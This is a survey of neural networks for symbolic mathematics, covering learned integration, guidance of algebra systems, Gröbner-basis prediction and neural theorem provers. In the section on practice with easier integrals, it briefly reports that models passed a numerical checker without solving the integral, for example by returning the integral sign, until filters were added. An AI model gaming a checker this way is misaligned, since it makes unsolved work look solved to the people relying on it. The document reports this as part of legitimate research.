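The overlap is still a good reason to test models on problems from other sources. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) notes that the original methods rarely pair an integrand with an integral of similar length, though such pairs are arguably more common in practice. Shafiq and colleagues report that there is no agreed benchmark for integration, although more than 72,000 problems exist for Rubi, a rule-based integrator. *Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection with Machine Learning* (2024) uses an independent set of 7,413 elementary problems from Maple's test suite, but the networks it tests only choose a method for Maple to use.

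### Small changes and simple sums

Davis had argued mostly from the system's design. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, ran experiments on Lample and Charton's trained model, using the version trained on data from all three generators. They took problems that the model solved and changed them slightly or added them together. They also tested basic functions with random whole-number coefficients of up to 100, a range the training data covered well. If checking an answer timed out, they counted it as correct.

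| Problem | First answer wrong | All 10 candidates wrong | All 50 candidates wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| A solved problem times a constant | 16.3% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Sum of two solved problems | 15.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| Sum of three solved problems | 43.6% | 36.5% | 21.5% |
| Sum of four solved problems | 79.2% | 69.0% | 52.5% |

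Many of the errors on basic functions were arithmetic errors. The integral of k₁ cos(k₂x) is (k₁/k₂) sin(k₂x). For 30 cos(39x), the model correctly reduced 30/39 to 10/13. For 17 cos(83x), it wrote sin(83x)/17, which has the right function, but the coefficient should be 17/83. It made no errors on k₁ ln(k₂x), where the answer only requires copying the coefficients into a fixed pattern.

The transformer could even fail to integrate a constant. The integral of −136 is −136x, but it produced x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. The roundabout form suggests it was not applying the simple rule for constants.

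The failures on sums are harder to attribute to arithmetic. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that can integrate each part should be able to integrate the whole. Welleck and colleagues kept the combined problems within the lengths seen in training, yet the model usually failed on sums of four problems that it had solved individually. When they added two powers, such as x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, the model's first answer was wrong 84.9% of the time. Some of these errors may come from unfamiliar numbers, since the exponents went up to 1,000 and numbers above 100 were rare in the training data.

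A program could prevent these failures by splitting the sum, sending each part to the model and adding the results. But splitting every sum would break other problems, such as the backward example above, where sin(eˣ) + x eˣ cos(eˣ) has an elementary integral but neither term does by itself. Backward data contain many such problems, which may be one reason the model did not learn to treat terms separately.

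Longer problems were also harder. On formulas with up to 15 operators and functions, as in training, the first answer was wrong 1.6% of the time. The rate rose to 10.7% at 20 and 59.2% at 35.

### What the checker contributes

More candidates helped, so some failures might have occurred because beam search missed a correct answer that the model ranked highly. Welleck and colleagues tested this on basic functions by collecting 500 candidates per problem. When none was correct, the model gave its top candidate a probability of about 0.94 on average, and the 500 together accounted for more than 99.4% of the total probability, so a better search would not have helped much. On forward problems where the model's first answer was wrong, it ranked the known correct answer below its own in 91.6% of cases.

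Checking more candidates makes up for some of this, but it takes longer. For 3,000 sums of powers, SymPy needed about five minutes to check one candidate per problem and more than two hours to check 50.

Kubota and colleagues solved more functions by giving the checker answers from different models. They trained four transformers and four LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, using different ways of writing the formulas. The best single model, an LSTM, solved 98.80% of the test functions, about 12 more than Mathematica. A combined system that accepted any answer with the right derivative solved 99.79%, leaving about five unsolved. The models tended to fail on different functions, so one could solve functions that another missed.

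Some of the eight received formulas as small pieces of the tree, which puts each operator next to the things it acts on. This raised the transformer's score from 97.48% to 97.73% but lowered the LSTM's from 98.80% to 98.14%. Building in the structure of formulas therefore helped little here, though the data set was small and narrow.

Lample and Charton state that an outside symbolic program, not the model, establishes whether a solution is valid. Davis goes further and calls the whole system entirely dependent on symbolic software that experts had developed over 50 years, because such software also helped to make the training data. The forward data depended on it most, since they required a complete integrator. The backward data required only differentiation, which is easy to program, and some simplification. In every case, though, exact rules ensured that the training examples were correct,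 and the network proposed answers.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Lample and Charton trained their model only on formulas. In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) started instead from mBART, a transformer already trained to translate English into Romanian. They fine-tuned it on 1 million problems of each type and trained a network of similar size from random weights on the same data. The table gives accuracy with one candidate.

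| Problems | Fine-tuned translation model | Trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward integrals | 87.4% | 79.4% |
| Backward integrals | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| Integrals by parts | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| First-order equations | 62.2% | 71.8% |
| Second-order equations | 17.9% | 39.9% |

Pretraining helped with two kinds of integral and seemed to reduce accuracy on differential equations. The choice of language made little difference. In a smaller experiment with nine translation models, accuracy on backward integrals ranged from 67.8% to 71.4%.

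The translation model still did poorly on problems generated differently from those it was trained on. After training on backward problems, it solved 12.8% of forward ones, compared with 9.3% for the model trained from random weights. After training on forward problems, the two models solved 7.3% and 6.9% of backward ones, respectively. Pretraining on ordinary language let the model learn from fewer examples, but it did little to reduce the model's dependence on how its training problems were generated.

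### Practice on easier integrals

Newer language models write out their working, and developers can train them by rewarding correct answers, without supplying any solutions. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, applied this to integration. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, a checker gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, and training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

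Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model has no successful attempt to learn from. Hard problems are therefore useless for training at first, so Simonds and Yoshiyama had the model generate easier versions of each problem, then easier versions of those.

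Their checker tests each proposed answer numerically at five random points between −10 and 10. At each point, it compares the answer with a numerical integral over a short interval and accepts differences of up to 1%. This is weaker than a symbolic check, and the researchers acknowledge that it may make mistakes. Early in the work, models could pass the check without solving the integral, for example by returning the integral sign itself as the answer, until the researchers added filters.

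Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, generated about 5,000 variants of 10 starting problems. Training on these variants raised its accuracy on 100 test integrals from 1% to 82%. The starting score was low partly because the test problems were chosen to be ones that this model could not solve and GPT-4o could. A better comparison is the same training on only the 10 original problems, where accuracy never rose above 3% and then fell to 0%.

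The model judged difficulty poorly. In the researchers' example, it proposes x²/(x⁴ + 1) as an easier version of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which has a standard integral, while the proposed version is much harder to integrate. About 8% of the variants in the Llama experiments were effectively unsolvable. The method still works because unsolved problems earn no reward and mostly waste computing time.

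Simonds and Yoshiyama then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on variants of old qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. On the 20 questions of the 2025 exam, its average score rose from 50% to 73%, roughly the qualifying mark. GPT-4o scored 42%, and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 80%. Most human entrants score between 15% and 30%, but they have only 20 minutes.

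The model was then trained on about 800 variants of each question it still got wrong, and it reached 90%. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison with o1. Their model had a numerical checker and extra training for each question, and a question counted as solved if a right answer appeared at any point during that training.

### Frontier models

The remaining errors in the Llama experiment resemble one of the old weaknesses. The model had learned individual techniques but struggled with integrals that required several of them or an unfamiliar substitution. Because it is a small model from the early days of this kind of training, its results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

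Those models probably no longer make the errors with coefficients, since the best of them now multiply 20-digit numbers correctly, and reducing 30/39 to 10/13 is far easier. They also have a way to avoid the failures on sums. Lample and Charton's model had to start writing the final answer immediately, whereas a model with a chain of thought can split a sum, integrate each term and collect the results. Both points are inferences. Repeating the tests of Welleck and colleagues on current models would settle them directly, and the problems are easy to generate.

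*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tests 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the same 133 problems with and without SageMath, a free algebra system. Models with SageMath can call it up to 15 times per problem. Only the access to the tool and the accompanying instructions differ between the two conditions. The problems come from across computational mathematics, so the overall scores do not measure skill at integration.

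Shafiq and colleagues point out that when a language model integrates step by step, nothing guarantees that each step is valid, even if the model becomes more accurate. Systems such as *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) do guarantee this, because a network chooses the integration rules and an exact program applies them. A user can still check a language model's final answer by differentiating it. But if the model finds no answer that passes, this does not prove that the function has no elementary integral.

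## Does a network do better guiding an algebra system than replacing it?

Lample and Charton's transformer writes the whole integral, and an algebra program can only accept or reject it. In another design, the network makes choices that an exact algorithm leaves open, such as which rule to try next. These choices affect how long the calculation takes but not whether its result is correct, so a bad one wastes time or, at worst, leaves the problem unsolved.

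### An integral as a sequence of rules

*AlphaIntegrator* (2024) uses a transformer to guide a symbolic engine through integration. The engine has 45 actions. Some apply a standard integral, and others rewrite the problem, for example by splitting a sum, substituting a new variable or integrating by parts. The transformer reads the current expression and outputs which part to change, which action to use and any parameters the action needs. The engine then carries out the action, or leaves the expression unchanged if the action isn't valid there.

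For ∫x³ cos(x²) dx, one successful sequence is:

| Step | Network's choice | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substitute y = x² | ∫ (y cos y)/2 dy |
| 2 | Take out the constant | ½ ∫ y cos y dy |
| 3 | Integrate by parts, with u = y and dv = cos y dy | ½ (y sin y − ∫ sin y dy) |
| 4 | Apply the standard integral of sin y | ½ (y sin y + cos y) |

The engine finally puts x² back in place of y, which gives ½ (x² sin(x²) + cos(x²)). In step 1 the network only had to choose the substitution. The engine divided by 2x, the derivative of x², and rewrote what was left in terms of y. If the network had chosen y = x³, the engine would have produced ⅓ ∫ y^(1/3) cos(y^(2/3)) dy. That is equally correct but harder to integrate, so the search would probably have to back up and try something else.

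To allow for such mistakes, the transformer proposes up to five steps at a time, and the engine carries out the valid ones. The search then continues from the most probable result, skipping expressions it has already explored. The search stops when no integral sign remains.

The transformer has only about 10 million parameters. It was trained on 42.5 million single steps, generated by running SymPy's step-by-step integrator on random expressions and extending the solutions through integration by parts. On 10,000 held-out expressions, the system solved 87.3% with a limit of 10 seconds each, while SymPy's integrator solved 83.3% with 120 seconds each. The system also explored about half as many expressions per solved problem, 12.9 against 25.6. It therefore searched better than the program that supplied its training examples. It also exposed gaps in that program, which failed on ∫x cosh x dx,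 for instance, because it did not apply integration by parts.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 65.5% of a sample of 1,000 of these problems. It usually chose the right method but made sign and arithmetic errors, which an exact engine prevents. Its score is poor evidence about current models. An exact engine also helped on the basic functions where Lample and Charton's model had done poorly. On k₁ cos(k₂x), the failure rate fell from 20.7% with ten candidates to 0% with five. On k₁ tan(k₂x), it fell only from 17.4% to 14.1%, so an exact engine does not help much when the search fails to find the right steps.

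In *SIRD*, Sharma, Nagpal and Balin (2023) trained a transformer to predict the next integration rule. When they put it inside SymPy's step-by-step integrator, the search explored a sixth as many branches. Running the network also takes time, so the search was not necessarily six times faster.

### Choosing among Maple's methods

Maple has about a dozen integration methods. It tries them in a fixed order and returns the first answer it finds, which may not be the simplest. For sin x, one method gives −cos x and another gives −2/(1 + tan²(x/2)). Both are right because they differ only by a constant.

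*Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection with Machine Learning* describes networks that predict which of 12 methods will give the shortest answer. A network that read each formula as a tree did better than one that read it as a sequence. The tree network also beat Maple's fixed order on generated problems, but was only competitive on independent problems from Maple's test suite. By August 2025, the developers of a later system, described in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, were preparing their code for inclusion in Maple.

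A related problem is to predict whether a method will work at all. Some of Maple's integration methods have a guard, a short piece of code that checks whether the method is worth trying. Barket, England and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, trained a small transformer for each method on 1.5 million integrals. The Trager method succeeded on only 16% of the integrals that passed Maple's guard, compared with 92% of those for which the transformer predicted success. For methods without a guard, the transformers predicted success or failure correctly 93% to 98% of the time.

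These transformers take about 0.09 seconds per integral, whereas the existing guards take around a millionth of a second. The transformers save time only if they prevent enough slow failed attempts, and Barket and colleagues left measuring this to future work. If a transformer wrongly rejects a method, Maple can still try it after the others fail.

In the transformer for the Risch method, an absolute-value sign counted strongly against trying the method. Experts agreed, because the method is designed for elementary functions and the absolute value is not one in this setting. This result may be useful even without a network, since a programmer could add a check for absolute-value signs to the ordinary code.

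### Gröbner bases

Systems of polynomial equations provide a second comparison of the two designs. Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner (2020), in *Learning Selection Strategies in Buchberger's Algorithm*, give the example

x³ + y² = 0 and x²y − 1 = 0

Any solution also satisfies a(x³ + y²) + b(x²y − 1) = 0 for all polynomials a and b. The set of all such combinations is the ideal of the system. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials that generates the same ideal, and so has the same solutions, but is easier to work with. In particular, dividing a polynomial by the basis leaves a remainder of 0 exactly when that polynomial belongs to the ideal. For linear equations, ordinary elimination finds such a basis.

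Buchberger's algorithm, from 1965, builds the basis from pairs of polynomials. It multiplies the two members of a pair so that their leading terms match, then subtracts. In the example, this gives

y(x³ + y²) − x(x²y − 1) = y³ + x

The algorithm divides the result by the polynomials it already has. If a remainder is left, it adds the remainder to the set and pairs it with every other member. Here y³ + x cannot be reduced, so the algorithm adds it to the set. Both new pairs leave a remainder of 0, so the algorithm stops with three polynomials. The new polynomial makes the system easy to solve because it gives x = −y³, and substituting this into x²y = 1 gives y⁷ = 1.

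Larger systems can have long queues of pairs. The algorithm reaches a correct basis whatever order it processes them in, but a bad one can make the calculation take orders of magnitude longer.

### Learning which pair to take next

Peifer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to score the waiting pairs, with higher rewards for calculations that needed fewer polynomial additions. They used binomials, which have two terms, because the algorithm then never produces polynomials with more than two terms, so the network's input keeps a fixed width. On random systems in three variables, the trained network needed 22% to 37% fewer additions than the best standard rule.

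The network did not transfer reliably to longer polynomials. On one set of slightly longer random polynomials, it averaged about 4,170 additions, compared with 872 for the best standard rule. It beat that rule on many of the systems but did very badly on others. The researchers had noticed that the network often chose pairs whose subtraction gave a polynomial of low degree, so they wrote a simple rule that does the same. This rule averaged 625 additions on the same set. As with the absolute-value sign, a person could extract something from the network that needed less computation to run, and in this case it also generalised better.

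Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) extended the method to general polynomials in *Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm*. Their program does the subtraction for every waiting pair and summarises each result with 17 statistics, such as its degree and number of terms, so the network's input has the same width however long the polynomials become. The table compares the network with the Normal rule, a standard method that picks the pair whose leading terms have the smallest least common multiple. Work is the average number of operations per system (one per pair plus the additions), and time is the total for 2,000 systems.

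| Variables | Maximum degree | Starting polynomials | Work, Normal | Work, network | Time, Normal | Time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 61 | 49 | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 196 | 220 | 18.7 s | 28.6 s |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 278 | 148 | 12.6 s | 10.1 s |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 1,176 | 642 | 97.1 s | 61.2 s |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 157 | 107 | 6.1 s | 7.2 s |

The network reduced the work on four of the five kinds of system but saved time on only two, because calculating the statistics and running the network take a lot of time. It saved the most seconds on the hardest systems, which is encouraging because easy systems don't need guidance, but these are still small random problems.

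### Writing the basis directly

With a different ordering of terms, the example system has the basis {y⁷ − 1, x + y³}, in which one polynomial contains only y and the other gives x in terms of y. In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) trained a standard transformer to write bases that mostly had this form, for systems with finitely many solutions and at most five variables.

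They made the training data backwards, much as Lample and Charton had, by choosing a random basis and then scrambling it with reversible operations, such as adding x times one polynomial to another. This took about 8 seconds for 1,000 five-variable examples, whereas the fastest algebra program they tried needed 164 seconds to recover the bases from the scrambled systems.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of coefficient. On bases of this form, the model got 86.5% to 93.7% exactly right when the coefficients were fractions. When they were remainders after division by 31, it got only 28.6% to 51.1% right, although it chose the right set of terms in 77% to 84% of cases. The model was better at finding the structure of the answer than at calculating its coefficients, as Lample and Charton's model had been on some simple integrals. The researchers do not expect transformers to become an efficient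 tool for Gröbner bases in general.

Wrong bases are also harder to detect than wrong integrals. Suppose a model answers {x + 1, y − 1} for the example system. This is a Gröbner basis, and dividing either original polynomial by it leaves 0, so it passes the two obvious tests. But its only solution is x = −1, y = 1, and the original system has six more solutions over the complex numbers. To rule out this answer, a checker also has to test whether x + 1 and y − 1 belong to the original ideal. Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational Algebra with Attention* that checking a predicted basis requires a full Gröbner computation, so predicting the basis first saves no computation.

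This matters less to someone who needs only one solution, because they can check it quickly by substituting it into the original equations. Breaking some encryption schemes, for example, requires only one solution.

### Larger systems

Polynomial systems make very long inputs. With five variables and degree up to 10, a single polynomial can have 3,003 terms, and a system of seven equations can take about 147,000 tokens. The computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the input's length.

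In *HATSolver*, Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025) built the structure of the problem into the transformer's attention. Their model first compares symbols within each term, then terms within each polynomial, then polynomials in the system, and finally passes the combined information back down. They also trained it on gradually harder problems. On systems with 13 variables, in arithmetic modulo 7, it got 47% to 61% of the bases exactly right, taking about four to five minutes for each. An ordinary transformer given the same training learned nothing useful.

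Two conventional programs, STD-FGLM and Msolve, finished at most a third of these problems within two hours, and only about 5% to 7% of the densest ones. This is the best case for replacing the algorithm, since a network cannot usefully guide a calculation that never finishes. But the model's errors are a serious problem at this size. It got about 99.8% of individual tokens right, yet roughly half of its bases contained an error. Malhou and colleagues could count the errors because they had made each problem from a known basis. A user with a new system would have no known basis, and a full check would require the calculation that the conventional programs could not finish.

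### Guidance with a fallback

Kera and colleagues (2025) use a transformer to speed up an exact algorithm for border bases, which generalise Gröbner bases for systems with finitely many solutions. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies each polynomial it has by each variable and checks whether the results add anything new. Most do not, and in one small example only two of twelve multiplications were necessary.

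The transformer predicts which multiplications will be useful, and the algorithm skips the rest. The algorithm calls the transformer at most five times in a calculation, near the end, where most of the time is spent. The ordinary algorithm then tries every candidate multiplication, so it still does any useful ones the transformer missed. The procedure provably always stops with a correct border basis.

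The researchers report a speed-up of up to 3.5 times, but that figure is based on a count of unnecessary multiplications. The average running time for five-variable systems fell from 7.60 to 2.58 seconds, a speed-up of about 2.9 times. They also wrote a faster elimination routine that uses no learning. Alone, it cut the average to 0.88 seconds, and adding the transformer cut it further to 0.60. The faster routine therefore helped more than the transformer, and it left less time for the transformer to save.

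The transformer remained useful on harder problems than those it was trained on. With four variables, it was trained only on systems built from polynomials of degree 2, but it still gave speed-ups of up to 1.8 times on systems of degree 8. Its predictions were probably less accurate there, but because of the fallback, mistakes could slow the computation without making the result wrong.

### Why most researchers choose guidance

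Shafiq and colleagues surveyed 76 studies of machine learning in computer algebra and found that most use learning to guide an algorithm. Only a few, on integration and Gröbner bases, try to replace one. They explain that exact results are the "unique selling point" of computer algebra, and even an exceptional model will sometimes be wrong. A guided algorithm can go into existing software without changing what users can rely on.

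The count of studies is evidence of what researchers prefer, not of which design performs better. Many of the studies are about choosing the variable order for cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm that divides space into regions where each given polynomial keeps the same sign. This choice suits guidance particularly well because the order often makes no difference to the user's analysis but can change the running time enormously.

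Research on that decision also shows why shared benchmarks matter. Early studies drew on a large public collection of problems, many of them from real applications. In 2023, two groups found that one of the six possible variable orders was best far more often than the others for the collection's three-variable problems. Models trained on the collection had partly learned this bias and did poorly on a balanced version. Training on data balanced by renaming the variables restored good performance.

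Nobody can yet run a similar check on the Gröbner-basis results, because the field has no large agreed benchmark. Most studies train and test on random systems from the same generator. Shafiq and colleagues (2026) left real benchmark systems to future work, so it is unknown whether the savings on random polynomials carry over to problems from robotics or cryptography. It is also unknown how well the replacement models would do on such problems, and nobody has compared them with the guided algorithms on a common set.

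Integration is closer to having a fair test. *Integration Test Problems*, a large collection built for the rule-based integrator Rubi, lists the best known answer to each problem and the number of steps Rubi takes to solve it. It could therefore test both models that write answers directly and systems that search for a sequence of rules, under the same time limit.

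## Can logical inference be built into a network?

When a network guides an algebra program, the rules stay outside the network and training cannot change them. This suits calculus, whose rules are exact and known, but is less suitable for a database about families or countries, where nobody has written down all the rules and two entries may use different words for the same relation. From 2017, several researchers therefore built the steps of logical inference into the network itself, so that training could adjust which symbols match and even find the rules. *Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models* (Barua, Das and colleagues, 2025) places this work in a phase between classical logic programs and large language models.

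### Working back from the goal

The starting point was backward chaining, the method behind the programming language Prolog. It begins with the statement to prove, called the goal, and works back to known facts. Suppose a database contains two facts and a rule:

parent(Rick, Beth)

parent(Beth, Morty)

grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)

X, Y and Z are variables, which can stand for anyone. To prove grandparent(Rick, Morty), the program first looks for a fact that states it. There is none, but the goal matches the conclusion of the rule if X is Rick and Y is Morty. That leaves two smaller goals, parent(Rick, Z) and parent(Z, Morty). The first fact proves parent(Rick, Z) if Z is Beth. The other goal then becomes parent(Beth, Morty), which is the second fact.

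All these matches are exact. If the question uses "grandpa" and the rule uses "grandparent", the proof fails unless someone has added a rule that connects the two words.

### Matching by similarity

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept the procedure but replaced the exact comparison of symbols. Their Neural Theorem Prover has a trainable vector for every relation and every name, and it scores the match between two symbols a and b by the distance between their vectors:

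similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖)

Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. A variable still matches anything. A proof's score is the lowest similarity score among its matches, and a goal's score is that of its highest-scoring proof.

Suppose the goal is grandpa(Rick, Morty), and the first fact now says father(Rick, Beth) instead of parent(Rick, Beth). With some invented distances, the proof needs these matches:

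| Match | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "grandpa" in the goal, "grandparent" in the rule | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| "parent" in the rule, "father" in the first fact | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| "parent" in the rule, "parent" in the second fact | 0 | 1 |

The names match exactly, so the proof scores 0.82. The prover also compares the goal directly with father(Rick, Beth), which requires treating Morty as Beth. If their vectors are 1.5 apart, their similarity is 0.22, and this proof can score no higher. The prover therefore gives the goal a score of 0.82.

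During training, the prover has to prove each known fact using only the rest of the database. It also receives false statements, which the training program makes by replacing names in true ones with random names. The loss is −ln(score) for a true statement and −ln(1 − score) for a false one. If grandpa(Rick, Morty) is true, the loss is 0.20, and training reduces it by moving "father" and "parent" closer together. If it is false, the loss is 1.71, and training moves them apart.

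Only the weakest match in the best proof sets the score, so each example adjusts very few vectors. Learning is slow at first, when all the vectors are random. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore also trained a joint version, in which the prover shares its vectors with ComplEx, a network that scores each statement without a proof.

### Learning the rules

The prover can also learn rules if a designer supplies their shape. A template such as

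r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y)

has trainable vectors in place of the relations r, s and t. After training, a program replaces each vector with the nearest known relation. The lowest similarity between a vector and its replacement serves as a measure of confidence in the rule.

One test used 1,158 facts about which countries are neighbours and where countries and subregions lie. The prover had to assign each of 20 test countries to one of five regions, such as Europe. Rocktäschel and Riedel made three versions of the task by removing more and more facts, and the prover learned the rule each version required.

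| Facts removed | Learned rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the test countries | X is in Y if X is in Z and Z is in Y | 0.90 |
| Also their subregions | X is in Y if X borders Z and Z is in Y | 0.63 |
| Also the regions of their neighbours | X is in Y if X borders Z, Z borders W and W is in Y | 0.32 |

The first rule is always true. The other two are only good guesses, since neighbouring countries can lie in different regions. A proof in this system therefore shows how the prover reached its answer, but unlike with a proof that Lean accepts, the answer can still be wrong if a learned rule or a similarity is misleading.

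The prover trained alone scored 90.8, 87.4 and 56.7 on the three versions, where 100 is a perfect ranking. ComplEx scored 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4, so the prover did better only on the hardest version, which required the longest chain. The joint version beat ComplEx on all three.

Rocktäschel and Riedel also reported strong results on three other small databases, but those figures were too high. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019), which Rocktäschel and Riedel co-wrote, reports an error in the original scoring program. On a database of kinship terms from an Australian Aboriginal community, the 2017 paper reported that the prover ranked the correct statement first in 48% of tests, or 76% with joint training. The corrected figure is 24%.

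### The number of proofs

In Prolog, most attempted matches fail, and each failure ends a line of search. In the neural version, almost no match fails, because any two symbols are similar to some degree. With a database of 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions produces a million proofs to score, because each condition can match any fact. A third condition would make it a billion. Training uses only the best proof. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2018) describes the full calculation as infeasible even for small databases.

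Their solution, which the 2019 paper developed into the Greedy Neural Theorem Prover, is to use only the facts and rules whose vectors lie closest to the current goal. When a proof needs a single match, this still finds the best proof, because the closest fact gives the best score. When a proof takes several steps, it can miss the best one, because a slightly worse first match might have led to a much better second one.

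The greedy prover could learn from 91,638 facts taken from Freebase, a large public database. Some of the test facts followed from known logical rules, which the prover did not receive. On these, it put the right answer among its top three 98.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best network that scored facts directly. Its learned rules gave it no advantage on the remaining test facts, where it scored 33.7%, compared with 37.0% for such networks.

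The looser matching can also produce odd proofs. To show that Congo is part of Africa, the greedy prover used the fact that Congo is an instance of "African country" and the similarity between "African country" and "Africa". The conclusion is true, but the argument is not logically valid.

In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed list of rules with a small network that takes the relation in the goal and generates a few rules for proving it. In the simplest version of their Conditional Theorem Prover, three linear functions turn the vector for "grandparent" into vectors for the rule's conclusion and its two conditions. On a database of relations between nations, the conditional prover generated two rules per goal, while the original prover had to try sixty.

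The table gives the share of tests in which each prover ranked the correct statement first, using the corrected scores for the original prover. The greedy prover is the version that builds its rules from known relations.

| Database | Facts | Original | Greedy | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship terms | 10,686 | 24% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Relations between nations | 2,565 | 45% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
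| Medical concepts | 6,529 | 70% | 76.1% | 75.2% |

The shortcuts did not reduce accuracy here. The later provers did far better on kinship terms, but they also differ from the original in ways other than the number of proofs they consider.

### Longer chains

The usual test of length generalisation in this field is CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about invented families. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) generated a random family tree, picked two people, and used backward chaining to find a chain of facts that determines their relationship. Crowd workers then turned short chains into stories, and a program joined these into longer ones. In one example, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother and Jim is Boyd's son, so Brett is Jim's grandfather. A system can receive either the story or a graph with the people as points and the stated relations as labelled links.

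Minervini and colleagues gave the conditional prover the graph, trained it on chains of two to four relations and tested it on chains of up to ten. Most ordinary networks handled one or two extra links, but their accuracy then fell quickly, even when the researchers had chosen their settings to do well on chains of nine. The conditional prover remained much more accurate, and Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, count it among the first methods with near-perfect accuracy on CLUTRR. The prover also learned readable rules, such as that a child's child is a grandchild and a partner's parent is an in-law.

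In *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, Khalid and Schockaert (2024) attribute this success to two features of the provers. The provers follow one path between the two people, whereas an ordinary graph network mixes information from every path that passes through a person. They can also combine the links in any order. Consider someone's father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother. The first four links lead to the father's cousin. If that relation never came up in training, a network that works only from left to right may be unable to continue. A prover can combine the last three links first. The daughter's brother's mother is the wife of the grandfather's brother, so she is the person's great-aunt.

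If this explanation is right, a network might get the same benefit without an explicit prover. *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) describes a transformer that stores a vector for each pair of people and updates it using their relations to a third person. The model beat other transformers by a wide margin on CLUTRR, though Das and colleagues rank it somewhat below the conditional prover. Khalid and Schockaert's graph network stores a probability for each possible relationship and rivalled the best hybrids with less than a hundredth of their parameters. Both designs have a strong inductive bias towards combining relations, so their results do not show that a plain transformer would learn to do it.

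The same bias is a weakness when one path is not enough. Das and colleagues give an example in which Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. John lives in Rome and has a schoolmate, so he is a child. Children live with their parents, so his mother Mary lives in Rome too. Mary and Bob are colleagues, and colleagues live in the same place, so Bob lives in Rome. The argument depends on the schoolmate, who is not on any path between Bob and Rome. The leading neural methods struggled on a benchmark of such problems. Khalid and Schockaert add that neural provers cannot use rules that conclude that one of several relations holds, as in "X overlaps Y or lies inside it".

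### Language models on the same stories

A transformer that reads the story has to extract the facts before it can combine them. To limit shortcuts, CLUTRR uses random names, test sentences that did not appear in training, and irrelevant facts in some stories. In the 2019 tests, BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, generalised much worse than a graph network that received the facts directly. Training on stories with irrelevant facts made the graph network more robust, but generally did not help the text models. The task is also hard for people under time pressure. Crowd workers got only 40% to 50% right on chains of more than three facts, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example they received, with chains of up to six.

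In early 2024, *LLMs for Relational Reasoning* found that large language models still performed worse than much smaller networks designed to learn such rules. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models, and a later revision added GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. The tests used 1,049 CLUTRR stories with chains of two to ten relations. In some tests, the language model only extracted the facts, an ordinary search found the paths between the two people, and a symbolic engine applied hand-written family rules. The table compares these results with the conditional prover's.

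| System | Input | Preparation for the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional prover | Graph | Training on chains of up to 4 | Near-perfect |
| GPT-4o, written steps | Story | Examples in the prompt | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o with symbolic engine | Story | Hand-written family rules | 67.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Story | None | 28.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, with symbolic engine | Story | Hand-written family rules | 65.4% |
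| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Story | None | 73.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning, with symbolic engine | Story | Hand-written family rules | 72.3% |

The comparison favors the prover, which started from a clean graph, was trained for the task, and chose among nine relations that ignore gender, while the rules in the other tests distinguish a grandson from a granddaughter. Comparing GPT-5 with and without the symbolic engine is more informative. The engine more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy with minimal reasoning but made almost no difference with medium reasoning, so at the medium setting GPT-5 could evidently combine the relations about as well as the hand-written rules did. Most of the remaining errors probably come from misread or ambiguous stories, since an engine that applies its rules exactly did no better.

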